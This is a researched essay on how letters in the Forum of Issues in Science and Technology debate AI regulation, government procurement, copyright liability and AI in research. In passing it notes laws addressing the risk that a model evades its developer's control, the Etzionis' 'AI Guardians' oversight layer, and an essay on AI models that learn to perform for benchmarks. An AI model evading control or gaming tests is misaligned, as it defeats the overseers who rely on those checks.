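# Debating AI policy in the Forum letters of Issues in Science and Technology

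## What the Forum section is and how letters reach it

*Issues in Science and Technology*, or *Issues* for short, is an American quarterly on science and technology policy. Its Forum section publishes letters from readers and experts responding to essays in earlier issues. Each letter is a few hundred words long, and topics range from crop monitoring to engineering education. Some letters discuss whether governments should regulate artificial intelligence, how public agencies should buy it, and how it affects jobs, copyright and scientific research.

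The journal began in fall 1984 as a joint project of the National Academy of Sciences, the National Academy of Engineering and the Institute of Medicine, whose elected experts advise the US government. Frank Press, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, explained its purpose in *From the Academies*, in the first issue. It was meant for executives in business and government and the leaders of public institutions, who he thought had too little coverage of policy questions with a technical core. The academies already published reports on such questions, often at the government's request, but these presented a consensus of expert opinion. Press wanted *Issues* to be an "independent journal of opinion" that would air all credible points of view, and he asked readers to join the debate. The Forum started in the second issue, according to *A 40-Year Conversation* (2023), an anniversary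 essay by the editor-in-chief, Lisa Margonelli.

Sources differ slightly on who publishes the journal. Its *Editorial Information* page lists the National Academy of Sciences and Arizona State University, as does *Issues in Science & Technology*, the journal's page in the Exact Editions digital archive. An older copy of the *Editorial Information* page and the National Academies' own website list the university with the umbrella body, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

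### From submission to publication

Essays on the journal's website end with an invitation to respond by writing to forum@issues.org. The web editors have put this invitation even under Press's 1984 statement. According to the submissions page, *Contact Us*, letters should be about 500 words and can address any topic that *Issues* has covered. The page lists no deadline or required credentials.

*Editorial Information* gives 4,000 to 5,000 words for a feature article and 2,000 to 2,500 for a shorter essay, which the journal calls a Perspective. A 500-word letter is about a tenth as long as a feature article, which leaves room for one or two points and perhaps an example. The editors do not seem to enforce the 500-word figure strictly. In the Winter 2025 exchange on workers and technology, one letter has roughly 300 words and the other somewhat more than 500.

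The editors prefer essay pitches of no more than a page, aim to answer them within one to two weeks, and then work closely with the author on argument and evidence. On the page describing this process, they do not explain how they choose among letters, whether they cut or rewrite the ones they accept, or whether the writer sees the changes. By contrast, The New Atlantis, another American magazine on science and technology, warns on its *Contact Us* page that its editors may edit letters for clarity and length.

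The journal also does not say whether it commissions letters, and its wording is ambiguous. The submissions page refers to "experts" who respond to essays, while the notice in the print edition refers to letters from "readers". The letters seem to be a mixture of commissioned and unsolicited. The president of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, answered an essay about giving unions a voice in technology research. A former program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research agency, answered two technologists after having watched their work from inside the agency. The editors may have asked such well-placed people to respond, but a journal with the readership that Press hoped for could also receive these letters unprompted. A 2026 letter whose writer gives no post, only the town of Kennewick, Washington, reads like ordinary reader's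 mail.

Accepted letters appear in print, online or both. The print Forum opens with a notice that *Issues* receives numerous letters and prints some of them, and it directs readers to the website for the rest. In the Summer 2023, Winter 2024 and Spring 2024 issues, the notice described the online letters as a "complete collection". By Summer 2025 the editors had changed this to "a fuller collection". The earlier wording suggests that the website has every letter, or at least every letter fit to publish, while the later wording means only that it has more than the print issue. The notices don't explain the change or give the number of letters received, so the share and kind of letters that the editors turn down are unknown.

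The online Forum has also changed. The website put all the Winter 2019 letters on one page, but recent issues give each exchange (an essay and the letters answering it) its own page and title. Margonelli wrote in 2023 that the staff wanted to make the online discussion timelier, bring in new voices and make letters easier to share on social media. Letters now seem to go up over a period of weeks. The website's running list of posts shows Fall 2025 letters among articles from December 2025, and a later version shows Winter 2026 letters among articles from January.

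### The AI policy

Under the journal's *AI Policy*, contributors to *Issues* agree to disclose any use of AI and not to use generative AI to write copy. The editors' reason is that conversations about building support for policy change can take place only among humans. They add that most of their authors are subject experts, not professional writers, and that the staff already spends much time helping them with argument and prose. The staff does use AI tools it has vetted, for transcription, search and answer engine optimization, which means preparing web pages so that AI search tools will find and use them. If the journal uses AI substantively for anything else, it promises to disclose how and why.

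The policy does not mention letters, but it most naturally applies to them, since someone who writes a letter is writing for the journal in the everyday sense. But the submissions page, where a prospective letter writer would look, bans generative AI only from "your pitch or article", and its paragraph on Forum letters does not mention AI. Unless the editors add a sentence about letters, someone who drafted one with a chatbot could claim in good faith to have broken no rule on that page.

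### Rebuttals and extensions

The two main kinds of letter are rebuttals and extensions. A rebuttal rejects the essay's main proposal or a premise that the proposal depends on. An extension accepts the essay's main claim and adds a case, a consequence, a further proposal or a problem the author left out.

Suppose an essay argues that the federal government should license AI tutoring software because it puts pupils at risk. A rebuttal might read, "A license would protect nobody, because the software changes every month and the inspectors would have approved a product that no longer exists." An extension might read, "Congress should create the license and also apply it to software that grades pupils' essays."

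A letter can both support an essay and object to it. A writer might agree that tutoring software puts pupils at risk, add evidence from her own school district, and still reject the proposed license because she would rather have districts test the software themselves. Real letters often mix support and objection. For example, Jessica Tillipman's letter on government purchases of AI supports the spirit of the essay it answers but objects to the burden that the proposed framework would place on contracting officers. When a letter is mixed, it helps to ask whether the essay's proposal would still be sound if the letter writer were right.

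### The exchanges on AI

The table lists eleven exchanges on AI between 2017 and 2026. It is a list of exchanges found, not a census.

| Essay | Essay's issue | Forum issue | Letters | Author's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni and Etzioni, "Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?" | Summer 2017 | Fall 2017 | 1 | No |
| Cassell, "Artificial Intelligence for a Social World" | Summer 2019 | Winter 2020 | – | No |
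| Paschkewitz and Patt, "Can AI Make Your Job More Interesting?" | Fall 2020 | Winter 2021 | 3 | No |
| "An AI Society" (group of essays) | Winter 2024 | Spring 2024 | – | No |
| Nguyen, "The Limits of Data" | Winter 2024 | Spring 2024 | – | No |
| Hickok and Hu, "Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights" | Spring 2024 | Summer 2024 | – | No |
| Gasser, "Governing AI With Intelligence" | Summer 2024 | Fall 2024 | 3 | No |
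| Ballantyne, Forlizzi and Weise, "A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development" | Fall 2024 | Winter 2025 | 2 | No |
| Goodyear, "Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?" | Fall 2024 | Winter 2025 | – | No |
| Sloane and colleagues | 2025 | Next issue | – | No |
| Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, "Charting a Course for AI in Science" | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | 4 | No |

The six exchanges marked with a dash have ten letters in all, which brings the total to 23. The smallest Forum page is *Eyes on AI*, a single letter from a bioethics scholar who found the Etzionis' essay too relaxed about regulation. Among the exchanges counted individually, the largest is *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery*, with four letters on *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, an essay by two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a coauthor. *AI and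 Jobs* and *Second-Order Effects of Artificial Intelligence* have three letters each, and *Workers and Technology* has two. The last is about technology at work in general, but it is included because the longer of its letters discusses AI directly.

Six of the eleven exchanges answer essays from 2024. One of the six answers *An AI Society* (2024), a set of short pieces by social scientists and humanities scholars. There were 11 pieces, according to *What Artificial Intelligence Might Bring* (2026), a later post on the journal's website. Even then, AI was a minor subject in the Forum as a whole. The Forum index for Winter 2025 has twelve exchanges, two of which are in the table. *Rules for Robots* (2026), the contents page for Summer 2026, has fifteen, and one is plainly about AI.

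The list probably misses some letters, because AI also comes up in exchanges on other subjects. In the Winter 2024 Forum, for example, David Rejeski of the Environmental Law Institute answered an essay on the history of science policy and complained in passing that companies now routinely test generative AI on the public. Searching essay titles for AI would not find that letter. The list may also miss the newest letters. The Summer 2026 issue contained essays on AI benchmarks, robotaxis, delivery robots, data centers and training for AI jobs. Letters on these would normally appear in the Fall 2026 issue, but a search in December 2026 found no Forum page for it.

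In ten of the eleven exchanges, the letters appeared one issue after the essay, which for a quarterly is about three months. The letters on Cassell's essay appeared two issues later, or about six months. These intervals are based on issue dates, and a letter may reach readers some weeks into its season. For example, the think tank New America dates one of the Winter 2025 letters January 8, 2025.

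Events can overtake an essay in the three months before letters about it appear. In the Summer 2025 Forum, Richard Meserve, president emeritus of the Carnegie Institution for Science, answered a Spring essay on science philanthropy that had apparently been drafted before the change of president in January 2025. He used most of his letter to describe the cuts in federal research funding since then. The lag was useful here because it let him bring the argument up to date, but it also means that part of what a letter adds may simply be later news.

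Each exchange in the table ends after one round of letters, with no published reply from the essay's author. A reader who finds an objection convincing therefore cannot learn from the Forum whether the author had an answer to it.

### How letters are cited

*Issues* gives its essays the full citation details of a journal article, but gives its letters fewer. Rutgers' *Prof. Andrews and Lina Moe* (2026), a university notice about the essay "Make Room for Robots", cites the essay with both authors' names, volume, issue, page numbers and a DOI, the permanent identifier that libraries and citation databases use to track a publication. The journal's suggested citation for the four letters on AI in science gives the title "AI Slop Risks Future Discovery", the journal's name, the volume and number, and the season. All four letters share this citation, which has no author, page numbers or DOI. The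 print edition gives each writer's name and post under the letter, but the website lists *What the Energy Transition Means for Jobs* and other letters under a generic author called "issues".

Letter writers and their employers classify the letters as they see fit. George Washington University's law school lists Tillipman (2024), *How to Procure AI Systems That Respect Rights*, in its repository of faculty publications. The entry gives the document type as "Article", names her as sole author and assigns the letter a number in the school's paper series. Its abstract describes the piece as an essay that "responds to a recent article" and does not use the word "letter". New America files Jyotishi (2025), *Worker Voice and Emerging Technology Development*, under "Article/Op-Ed". Its summary says that Shalin Jyotishi "joined" Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO president, in contributing to an article. In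 the Forum, the two wrote separate letters, one after the other, and neither letter mentions the other.

One catalog can list a letter of a few hundred words as a faculty article and another can list it as an op-ed, while the journal's own suggested citation includes it anonymously under a group title. Anyone crediting an argument to a particular person has to name the letter writer and the essay in full, because the suggested citation does neither.

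## Letters that dispute an essay's proposal

In three of the exchanges on AI, letter writers objected to an essay's proposal. The essays were about whether governments should regulate AI in general, how governments should buy it, and who should be liable when it copies a song. Five of the six letters at least partly rebut the essays. The sixth supports its essay but raises a legal point that later mattered more than the objections did.

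### Regulating AI in general (2017)

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (2017), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, argued against regulating AI as a whole. They thought the term covered too many technologies, with different risks in different fields, for one set of rules. They also found the main argument for general control, that superintelligent machines might dominate or destroy humanity, too speculative. They held that machines have no goals of their own, however clever they become, and that the idea that intelligence could turn into motivation belonged "in the movies." They argued that international rules would be hard to agree on because people in many countries were already developing AI, and that a general slowdown would lead to deaths because AI already helped to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions.

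The Etzionis made an exception for weapons, which they divided into three levels. With a "human-in-the-loop" weapon, a person chooses the target and orders the use of force. They gave Israel's Iron Dome missile defense as an example. A "human-on-the-loop" weapon, such as a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea, can select and fire on targets, but a person can override it. A fully autonomous weapon has no human input. They favored a pause in development while countries tried to agree to ban at least the fully autonomous kind.

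The Etzionis proposed "AI Guardians" for smart machines of all sorts, a second layer of AI programs that would keep the first within set limits. A Guardian would stop a weapon from attacking a school, or a driverless car from learning to speed because the cars around it do. The Etzionis doubted that human supervisors could do this unaided, since people cannot react in a split second or follow how learning systems reach decisions. Humans would keep the power to switch off both layers. The Etzionis also asked for a nonpartisan body to review the evidence on jobs. If the review showed that major action was needed, a presidential commission would consider responses such as a basic income or shorter working weeks.

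The one published letter, in the Fall 2017 Forum of *Issues in Science and Technology*, came from Wendell Wallach, a scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale's bioethics center. Wallach agreed that fear of extinction did not justify regulating all AI development. He objected mainly that the Etzionis, by discussing only extinction, weapons and jobs, gave the false impression that AI would need very little governance. He named other problems, including biased outputs, privacy and data rights, and called for standards, testing, oversight and a way to enforce them.

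This objection largely succeeds. The Etzionis discussed opaque systems at some length, but they proposed AI Guardians as the remedy and never said who would make companies install them. A rule requiring oversight software in cars or weapons would be a specific regulation, so their argument against general regulation does not apply to it. Wallach could have pressed them on this, but his letter does not mention AI Guardians, the essay's most original proposal.

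Wallach's criticism of the section on weapons is only partly fair. He was right that much of the debate concerned how much "meaningful human control" a decision to kill requires. A weapon with a human in the loop might still involve too little control, for instance if the operator has two seconds to approve a target that a computer picked, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover it. But Wallach also accused the Etzionis of suggesting that a ban would interfere with using robots to clear mines or rescue soldiers, which they had not done. They mentioned those uses when raising a separate question, whether it is ethical to send a person into danger when a robot could go instead.

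The two sides barely disagree about jobs. Wallach wrote that technological unemployment is a political and economic problem, not one of AI governance, and the Etzionis had asked their commission to look for responses other than slowing the technology down.

Some governments now consider loss of control over AI a realistic enough risk to address in law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers loss of control.

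*Issues in Science and Technology* has added questions and answers, labeled as optimized for answer engines, to the web page of the Etzionis' essay. This summary lists bias in decisionmaking among the risks the essay highlights, but the essay does not discuss biased decisions. Anyone who reads only the summary might therefore think Wallach's main objection is mistaken. The summary also leaves out weapons, jobs and AI Guardians.

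### Buying AI for government (2024)

*Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights* (2024), by Merve Hickok and Evanna Hu, opens with the case of Randal Reid. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested him for a theft in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to surveillance footage, and he spent a week in jail.

Their argument starts from how agencies get AI. They rarely build it themselves, and they buy it much as they buy other software, judging bids on cost and the vendor's past performance. No rule makes vendors show that a system works in real conditions. The federal government is also the largest buyer in the world, its grants carry its purchasing rules to state and local agencies, and many vendors sell to all of them. Hickok and Hu concluded that federal purchasing rules could protect people before Congress passed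 any broader law. They would have each agency take four steps:

1. Show, with evidence, that the system works in its intended setting and performs better than other methods.
2. Assess the assumptions and design decisions behind the system for their effects on communities.
3. Reduce any harms that the assessment predicts, and do not buy the system if that is impossible.
4. Make sure the system is transparent enough for people to contest its results, including in court.

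Vendors would have to support their claims with peer-reviewed research. They would also have to disclose basic facts about their training data and testing before the agency awarded the contract, while it still had leverage. Agencies could not buy systems built on invalid science, and Hickok and Hu count emotion analysis and predictive policing among them.

The essay anticipated two objections. The first was that strict requirements would complicate purchasing and drive companies away. The essay replied that successful businesses would hardly abandon such a big market. The second was that higher costs and slower adoption would help China sell AI to less conscientious governments. The essay compared this reasoning to designing passenger planes without seatbelts because it is simpler.

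Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, disputed the first answer and the assumption that agencies could carry out the steps. She wrote that the contracting officers who handle government purchases were overworked and dwindling in number, and that a framework that added to their work was "doomed to fail." She also wrote that new requirements would deter small and new companies, and that Hickok and Hu had dismissed this concern without citing data.

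Tillipman was right about small companies. A large contractor can spread the cost of a human rights assessment over many sales, but a ten-person firm bidding for its first contract cannot, so saying that successful businesses will stay does not answer her objection. Her letter has no data either, though, and "doomed" is too strong. Hickok and Hu put much of the burden of proof on vendors because they did not expect purchasing staff to evaluate technical claims, and they asked for AI training for those staff. Officials would still need time to read the evidence, but that is a reason to hire more of them or to reserve the full procedure for risky systems. Tillipman instead advised Hickok and Hu to write for trade publications, speak at procurement conferences and win over purchasing staff. This might lead to better rules, but it would not require vendors to disclose anything.

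In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) describe a procedure in San José, California, that does single out risky systems. The city's privacy office approves low-risk purchases without further review. For high-risk purchases, it conducts an impact assessment and has the vendor complete a fact sheet on training data, performance and updates. The office has no dedicated budget line.

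Kim and Kesari also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Standard boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These counts are a crude measure, since one strict clause on testing could do more than ten vague ones, but they fit Hickok and Hu's claim that governments buy AI like other software. The memo gives less support to their hope that federal rules would spread to the states. In another set of more than 600 state contracts, over four-fifths were negotiated through a cooperative program, in which one state agrees on terms with a vendor and other states adopt them. Improving that program's contract template might reach state agencies sooner than a federal rule would.

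An engineering professor at Arizona State University listed eight problems that make AI hard to regulate, most of which have little to do with purchasing. One, for example, is that criminals ignore regulation, but criminals do not bid for government contracts. Two of the problems do apply to purchasing. AI changes faster than legal frameworks can, and extra steps would slow an already slow purchasing system. Rules are also hard to change or remove once they are in place.

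The objection about speed is sound, since the four steps would slow many purchases. Inertia is a better argument against long contracts than against safeguards. The 600 contracts averaged seven years, and Hickok and Hu wanted agencies to keep reassessing systems after buying them, perhaps at each renewal. The Arizona State professor preferred "soft law" to regulation because it is easier to adapt.

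A law professor at William & Mary, whose letter supports the essay, distinguished hard law, meaning statutes with enforceable consequences, from soft law, which includes the policies and procedures of the executive branch. The professor classed two recent measures as soft law, Executive Order 14110, which was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the guidance that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued in March 2024 to carry it out. As a precedent for protecting civil rights through purchasing, the professor cited a Labor Department office that polices equal employment among federal contractors. Its authority came partly from statutes and partly from Executive Order 11246 of 1965. The professor argued that preventing AI discrimination would also take both kinds of law, and pointed to a bipartisan Senate bill that would have agencies evaluate AI before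 buying it.

Events soon supported this argument. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office that month and Executive Order 11246 the next day. The statutes that the Labor Department office enforces to protect disabled workers and veterans remained law because a president cannot repeal them. In April OMB replaced the Biden guidance with two memorandums, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The new memorandums kept some of what Hickok and Hu wanted, including testing and an impact assessment before an agency uses a "high-impact" system. In July Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality."

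Purchasing rules were therefore as quick to adopt as Hickok and Hu had hoped, but a new president could quickly redirect them. The adaptability that the Arizona State professor valued also made the rules easy to revoke. The print edition of *Issues in Science and Technology* included only Tillipman's letter, not the two professors' letters.

### Liability for what AI produces (2024–2025)

The legal scholar Michael Goodyear built *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (2024) around an invented student, Shane, who asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for love song lyrics. Shane sets them to music and posts a recording on YouTube, where it gets 100,000 views. He does not realize that the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story." US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000.

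When a machine makes a copy, American courts ask whose "volition" caused it, or, as one court put it, who pressed the button. Courts held, for example, that a viewer who taped a program with a remote video recorder had made the copy, not the company. Goodyear argued that with generative AI the test usually identifies neither the user nor the developer, because neither can predict the output's wording. Since the AI system determines the wording, he proposed that the law treat the system as a legal person, like a corporation, and as the direct infringer. The developer would be liable only indirectly, for example if it learned of a specific infringement and did not act to prevent similar ones. He called this duty "notice-and-revision."

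Both letters in *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) rejected legal personality for AI. A management professor at New York University disputed the premise that users lack control. The professor saw AI as a tool like a photocopier and wanted users to check its output with plagiarism or copyright-detection software before sharing it. A law professor at the University of Texas proposed a negligence rule that would require companies to take reasonable precautions when designing their systems. The Texas professor opposed making companies liable for every infringing output because measures that limit infringement also block some lawful uses. Companies receive only a small part of the social value of those uses, so the professor argued that such liability would lead them to block too much.

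| Rule | Result for Shane | Result for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Goodyear's notice-and-revision | Not liable for the lyrics Claude generated, unless he had encouraged infringement | Liable if it knew of the problem and failed to prevent similar lyrics |
| User responsibility | Liable, since he could have checked the lyrics before posting | Not liable, but encouraged to build in checks |
| Producer negligence | Not addressed | Liable if it had not taken reasonable precautions in design |

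In Shane's story, Claude generated the lyrics, and Shane then sang and posted them. Goodyear's rule covers Claude's generation of the lyrics. Under ordinary copyright law, Shane would probably still be liable for singing and posting them, since he chose to post the song and infringement does not require intent. The NYU letter is persuasive about posting, but the comparison with a photocopier does not fit the generation of the lyrics, because someone at a photocopier has the original in hand, whereas Shane did not know he was copying anything. Software that looks for matching text might also miss lyrics that are similar but not identical.

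The Texas professor's objection is stronger. Even without the AI's legal personality, Goodyear's rule would still require companies to act once they are notified of infringement. Treating the AI as a legal person does have a technical use, because indirect liability normally requires that someone else has infringed directly. But lawmakers could set the standard for companies openly, as the letter recommends. A duty that starts with a notice also does not address the first infringement, whereas a negligence standard covers the company's earlier design choices. Under that standard, however, courts would have to decide which precautions were reasonable for a fast-changing technology, and the letter gives no example of a system that would pass or fail.

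A German court has since adopted a stricter rule than any of the three. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a song-lyrics case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court counted both the lyrics memorized in the model and those delivered to users as reproductions. According to DW, the German broadcaster, OpenAI had argued that users, if anyone, were responsible for outputs. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court held OpenAI responsible because it had trained the models on the lyrics and controlled the models' architecture, and because simple prompts had produced the outputs.

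Goodyear and the court both relied on the fact that the model generates the specific words. Goodyear concluded that the developer had not caused the copying, while the court held the developer responsible for the model it had built. The ruling also contradicts the NYU letter, at least where the prompt is simple. But it may not settle a case like Shane's, because ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics exactly or in large part, and Shane's lyrics only resemble Swift's.

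The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in 2026 and again found infringement in the outputs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Neither judgment was final when the music site laut.de published its report *KI-Urteil* (2026) at the end of July.

The US Supreme Court has made both notice-and-revision and negligence harder to adopt. Its March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* concerned an internet provider that had received over 163,000 notices about its subscribers in roughly two years, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). The court held that knowing about infringement is not enough for indirect liability. The provider must have encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains in *The Supreme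 Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*. Goodyear's rule penalizes a company for failing to act on what it knows, so it would now probably need legislation. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, expects the decision to also limit negligence theories. The Texas professor had already acknowledged that copyright law has no negligence standard.

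Music publishers are testing these questions in two lawsuits against Anthropic over song lyrics. In the first, they cited Anthropic's guardrails against reproducing lyrics as evidence that it knew users were infringing, according to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*. Under a negligence rule, the same guardrails would count in Anthropic's favor. The publishers' *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed two days before the *Cox* decision, argues that Anthropic itself "engaged in volitional conduct," which applies Goodyear's test to the developer. After *Cox*, the publishers dropped a claim in the second suit that Anthropic was vicariously liable for its users' infringement, Christopher Wieduwilt reported on a website about AI and music.

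In August, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the claim about outputs in the second suit because the complaint gave no example of an infringing output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). On November 4, the judge dismissed claims in that suit but let the publishers amend their complaint, Law360 reported in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

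The first suit may depend on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. At a hearing on October 21, the judge said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that she made no ruling that day. Neither Goodyear nor the letter writers considered that lyrics like Shane's might be fair use, in which case nobody would be liable for them.

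## Letters that extend an essay's argument

Some letters that extend an essay would change what a reader does about the problem, while others add little beyond agreement. The most recent respond to a 2026 essay on how scientists use AI.

### AI in science (2026)

In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, Catherine Aiken, Steph Batalis and Greg Tananbaum argued that scientists were taking up AI faster than they were learning to use it well. They cited a 2025 global survey of researchers, in which 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. Only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. They blamed incentives, because careers depend on publishing, AI makes publishing faster, and money is flowing to AI research while funding for other research is under threat.

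Aiken and Batalis use AI heavily. Their center has language models clean the records of hundreds of millions of publications, and preparing such work now takes weeks or days instead of months. People still choose the data and check the results. Aiken and Batalis worry about what researchers lose when they hand over reading, analysis and writing. Structural biologists know that a predicted protein structure is probably wrong in some way and adjust their conclusions, but many AI systems have limits that their users cannot see.

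The essay proposed permanent forums where scientists, funders, companies and officials would discuss what AI should do in research, along with more money for studying how well AI does it. It compared the forums to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. It did not propose specific rules for the forums to consider, which left the letter writers much to add.

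#### Preprints and model collapse

One letter came from the chair of the advisory committee of PREreview, a project for reviewing preprints (papers posted before peer review). PREreview's *People* page lists the chair as Christopher Steven Marcum. He noted that the essay had overlooked preprints, which AI threatens because companies collecting training data strain preprint servers and authors fill them with "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written work.

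Invented citations are one sign of slop. *Nature* reported an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer science conferences. In 2025, 2.6% of the papers had at least one citation that may have been invented, up from about 0.3% in 2024. These papers had passed review, so the rate may be higher among preprints.

Marcum cited a one-year ban that arXiv, the largest preprint server in physics and computer science, now imposes on people who submit unchecked AI text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the ban on X, 404 Media reported. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the AI wrote, so Marcum described the ban correctly, but another of the four letters describes it too broadly, as a penalty for errors introduced by AI. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it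 at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

Invented references, the evidence that triggers a ban, may also become rarer. The librarian Aaron Tay checked 100 references from specialized academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify citations with ordinary code. The tools sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and a moderator would have to read the paper to notice.

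Marcum's most serious warning was about model collapse, in which models degrade because they train on the output of earlier models. Suppose one paper in 10,000 mentions a rare finding. If a model learns that frequency perfectly and then writes 10,000 papers, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, a new model trained only on those papers could not learn the finding, and each further generation would lose more. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this degradation in *Nature* in 2024 by training language models on text from earlier models. When they kept 10% of the original human data, the damage was much smaller.

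Marcum thought collapse was likely once AI text outnumbered human text in the scholarly record. But new papers add to the old ones rather than replace them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation trains only on the previous one's output. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its original level, even though the human share of the data keeps shrinking. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models.

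*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) is less reassuring. It found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The paper counts this plateau as collapse, but Marcum predicted a decline, for which the evidence is weaker. Models may still learn false claims from bad papers, which is a simpler harm.

Marcum also feared that innovation might "implode" as researchers leaned on AI and models lost the ability to offer anything new. Mathematical work in 2026 is evidence against the second concern. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard questions. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.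 Mathematics is a favorable case, however, because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas a claim in biology may take months of laboratory work to test. The proof is also little evidence about whether people who use AI will remain original.

#### A Medicare pilot

The writer from Kennewick, Washington, took up an AI system outside the laboratory. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, is testing a program called WISeR for six years in six states, including Washington. The program uses AI to screen requests for selected procedures before treatment, with the aim of reducing fraud and unnecessary care. The writer asked how anyone could evaluate a program that changes the behavior it is supposed to measure. The argument has four steps:

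1. A conventional trial assumes that conditions stay fairly stable, so that researchers can attribute a change in results to the intervention.
2. Once doctors and hospitals know that an AI system influences decisions, they change how they document cases. Consultants and software companies help them, sometimes with AI of their own.
3. These changes alter the data, so the same entry in a medical record may no longer mean the same thing about the patient.
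4. Later versions of the AI may learn from the altered data, and people then adapt to those versions.

The evaluators may therefore be measuring how people adapt to the AI rather than how well it works. Suppose the system rejects 300 of every 1,000 requests for a knee operation in its first year and 100 in its third. Evaluators couldn't tell from the rejection rate whether doctors had stopped requesting unnecessary operations, which is what Medicare wants, or had learned which phrases win approval and were operating on the same patients as before.

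This is a real problem, but the pilot can still be evaluated. Medicare could compare the six states with similar states that lack the program. The difference between them would include the effects of adaptation, as it should, because doctors would also adapt to a national program. The comparison would not show whether the AI judges individual cases correctly, and it would be less reliable if software companies sold the same adapted products everywhere. Evaluators would also need evidence from sources other than the applicants, such as later hospital admissions or independent examinations of a random sample of patients.

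Doctors would also adapt to a published checklist, so the problem is not unique to AI. The writer granted that economists and others had long studied such systems, but thought it was new that nobody, perhaps not even the developers, fully understands how the AI decides. That makes evaluation harder, but it may also make the system harder to game at first. The letter has no data from the pilot, so its closing claim that the essay's picture of hurried adoption "certainly" fits WISeR is unsupported.

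*Issues in Science and Technology* printed a related essay in the same issue, "Escaping AI's Measurement Trap", about benchmarks that don't account for how AI models have learned to perform for the test. In the Medicare case, by contrast, people adapt to the AI.

#### Public trust

Writers at the University of Utah, Duke University and the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin warned that AI could make the public lose trust in science. They expected errors in AI-assisted papers to enter the training data of later models and lead to more errors. The body of evidence would become less reliable, and eventually the public would notice. They thought disclosure rules did not address the underlying problem. They also wrote that scientists seemed unworried, citing a 2025 *Nature* survey in which two-thirds thought it appropriate to have AI write a paper's first draft.

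The letter cited, as a current safeguard, the refusal of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider applications with sections "substantially developed by AI." The quotation is accurate, but the rule was not recent. NIH issued the notice on July 17, 2025, according to Emory University's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, about a year before the letter. The rule also prohibits such applications rather than requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI, although NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) allows limited use to reduce administrative work.

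The letter does not mention the other half of the policy, which limits each lead researcher to six applications a year. The limit comes closer to addressing the underlying cause, as the writers wanted institutions to do, because it removes the reward for submitting large numbers of applications. Its effect will be small at first, since only 1.3% of applicants exceeded six in 2024.

Trust may depend less on reliability than the letter assumes. In *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research*, a survey of 1,465 people in the UK, 77% supported public funding for research in general, but only 42% did when it involved generative AI. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust the science and the scientists less if the researchers had used it. They were reacting to the use of AI itself, before any finding had failed. Marcum's proposal to train researchers to write full disclosures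 might therefore lower trust for a while, even in sound work, but concealment would do more damage once someone found out.

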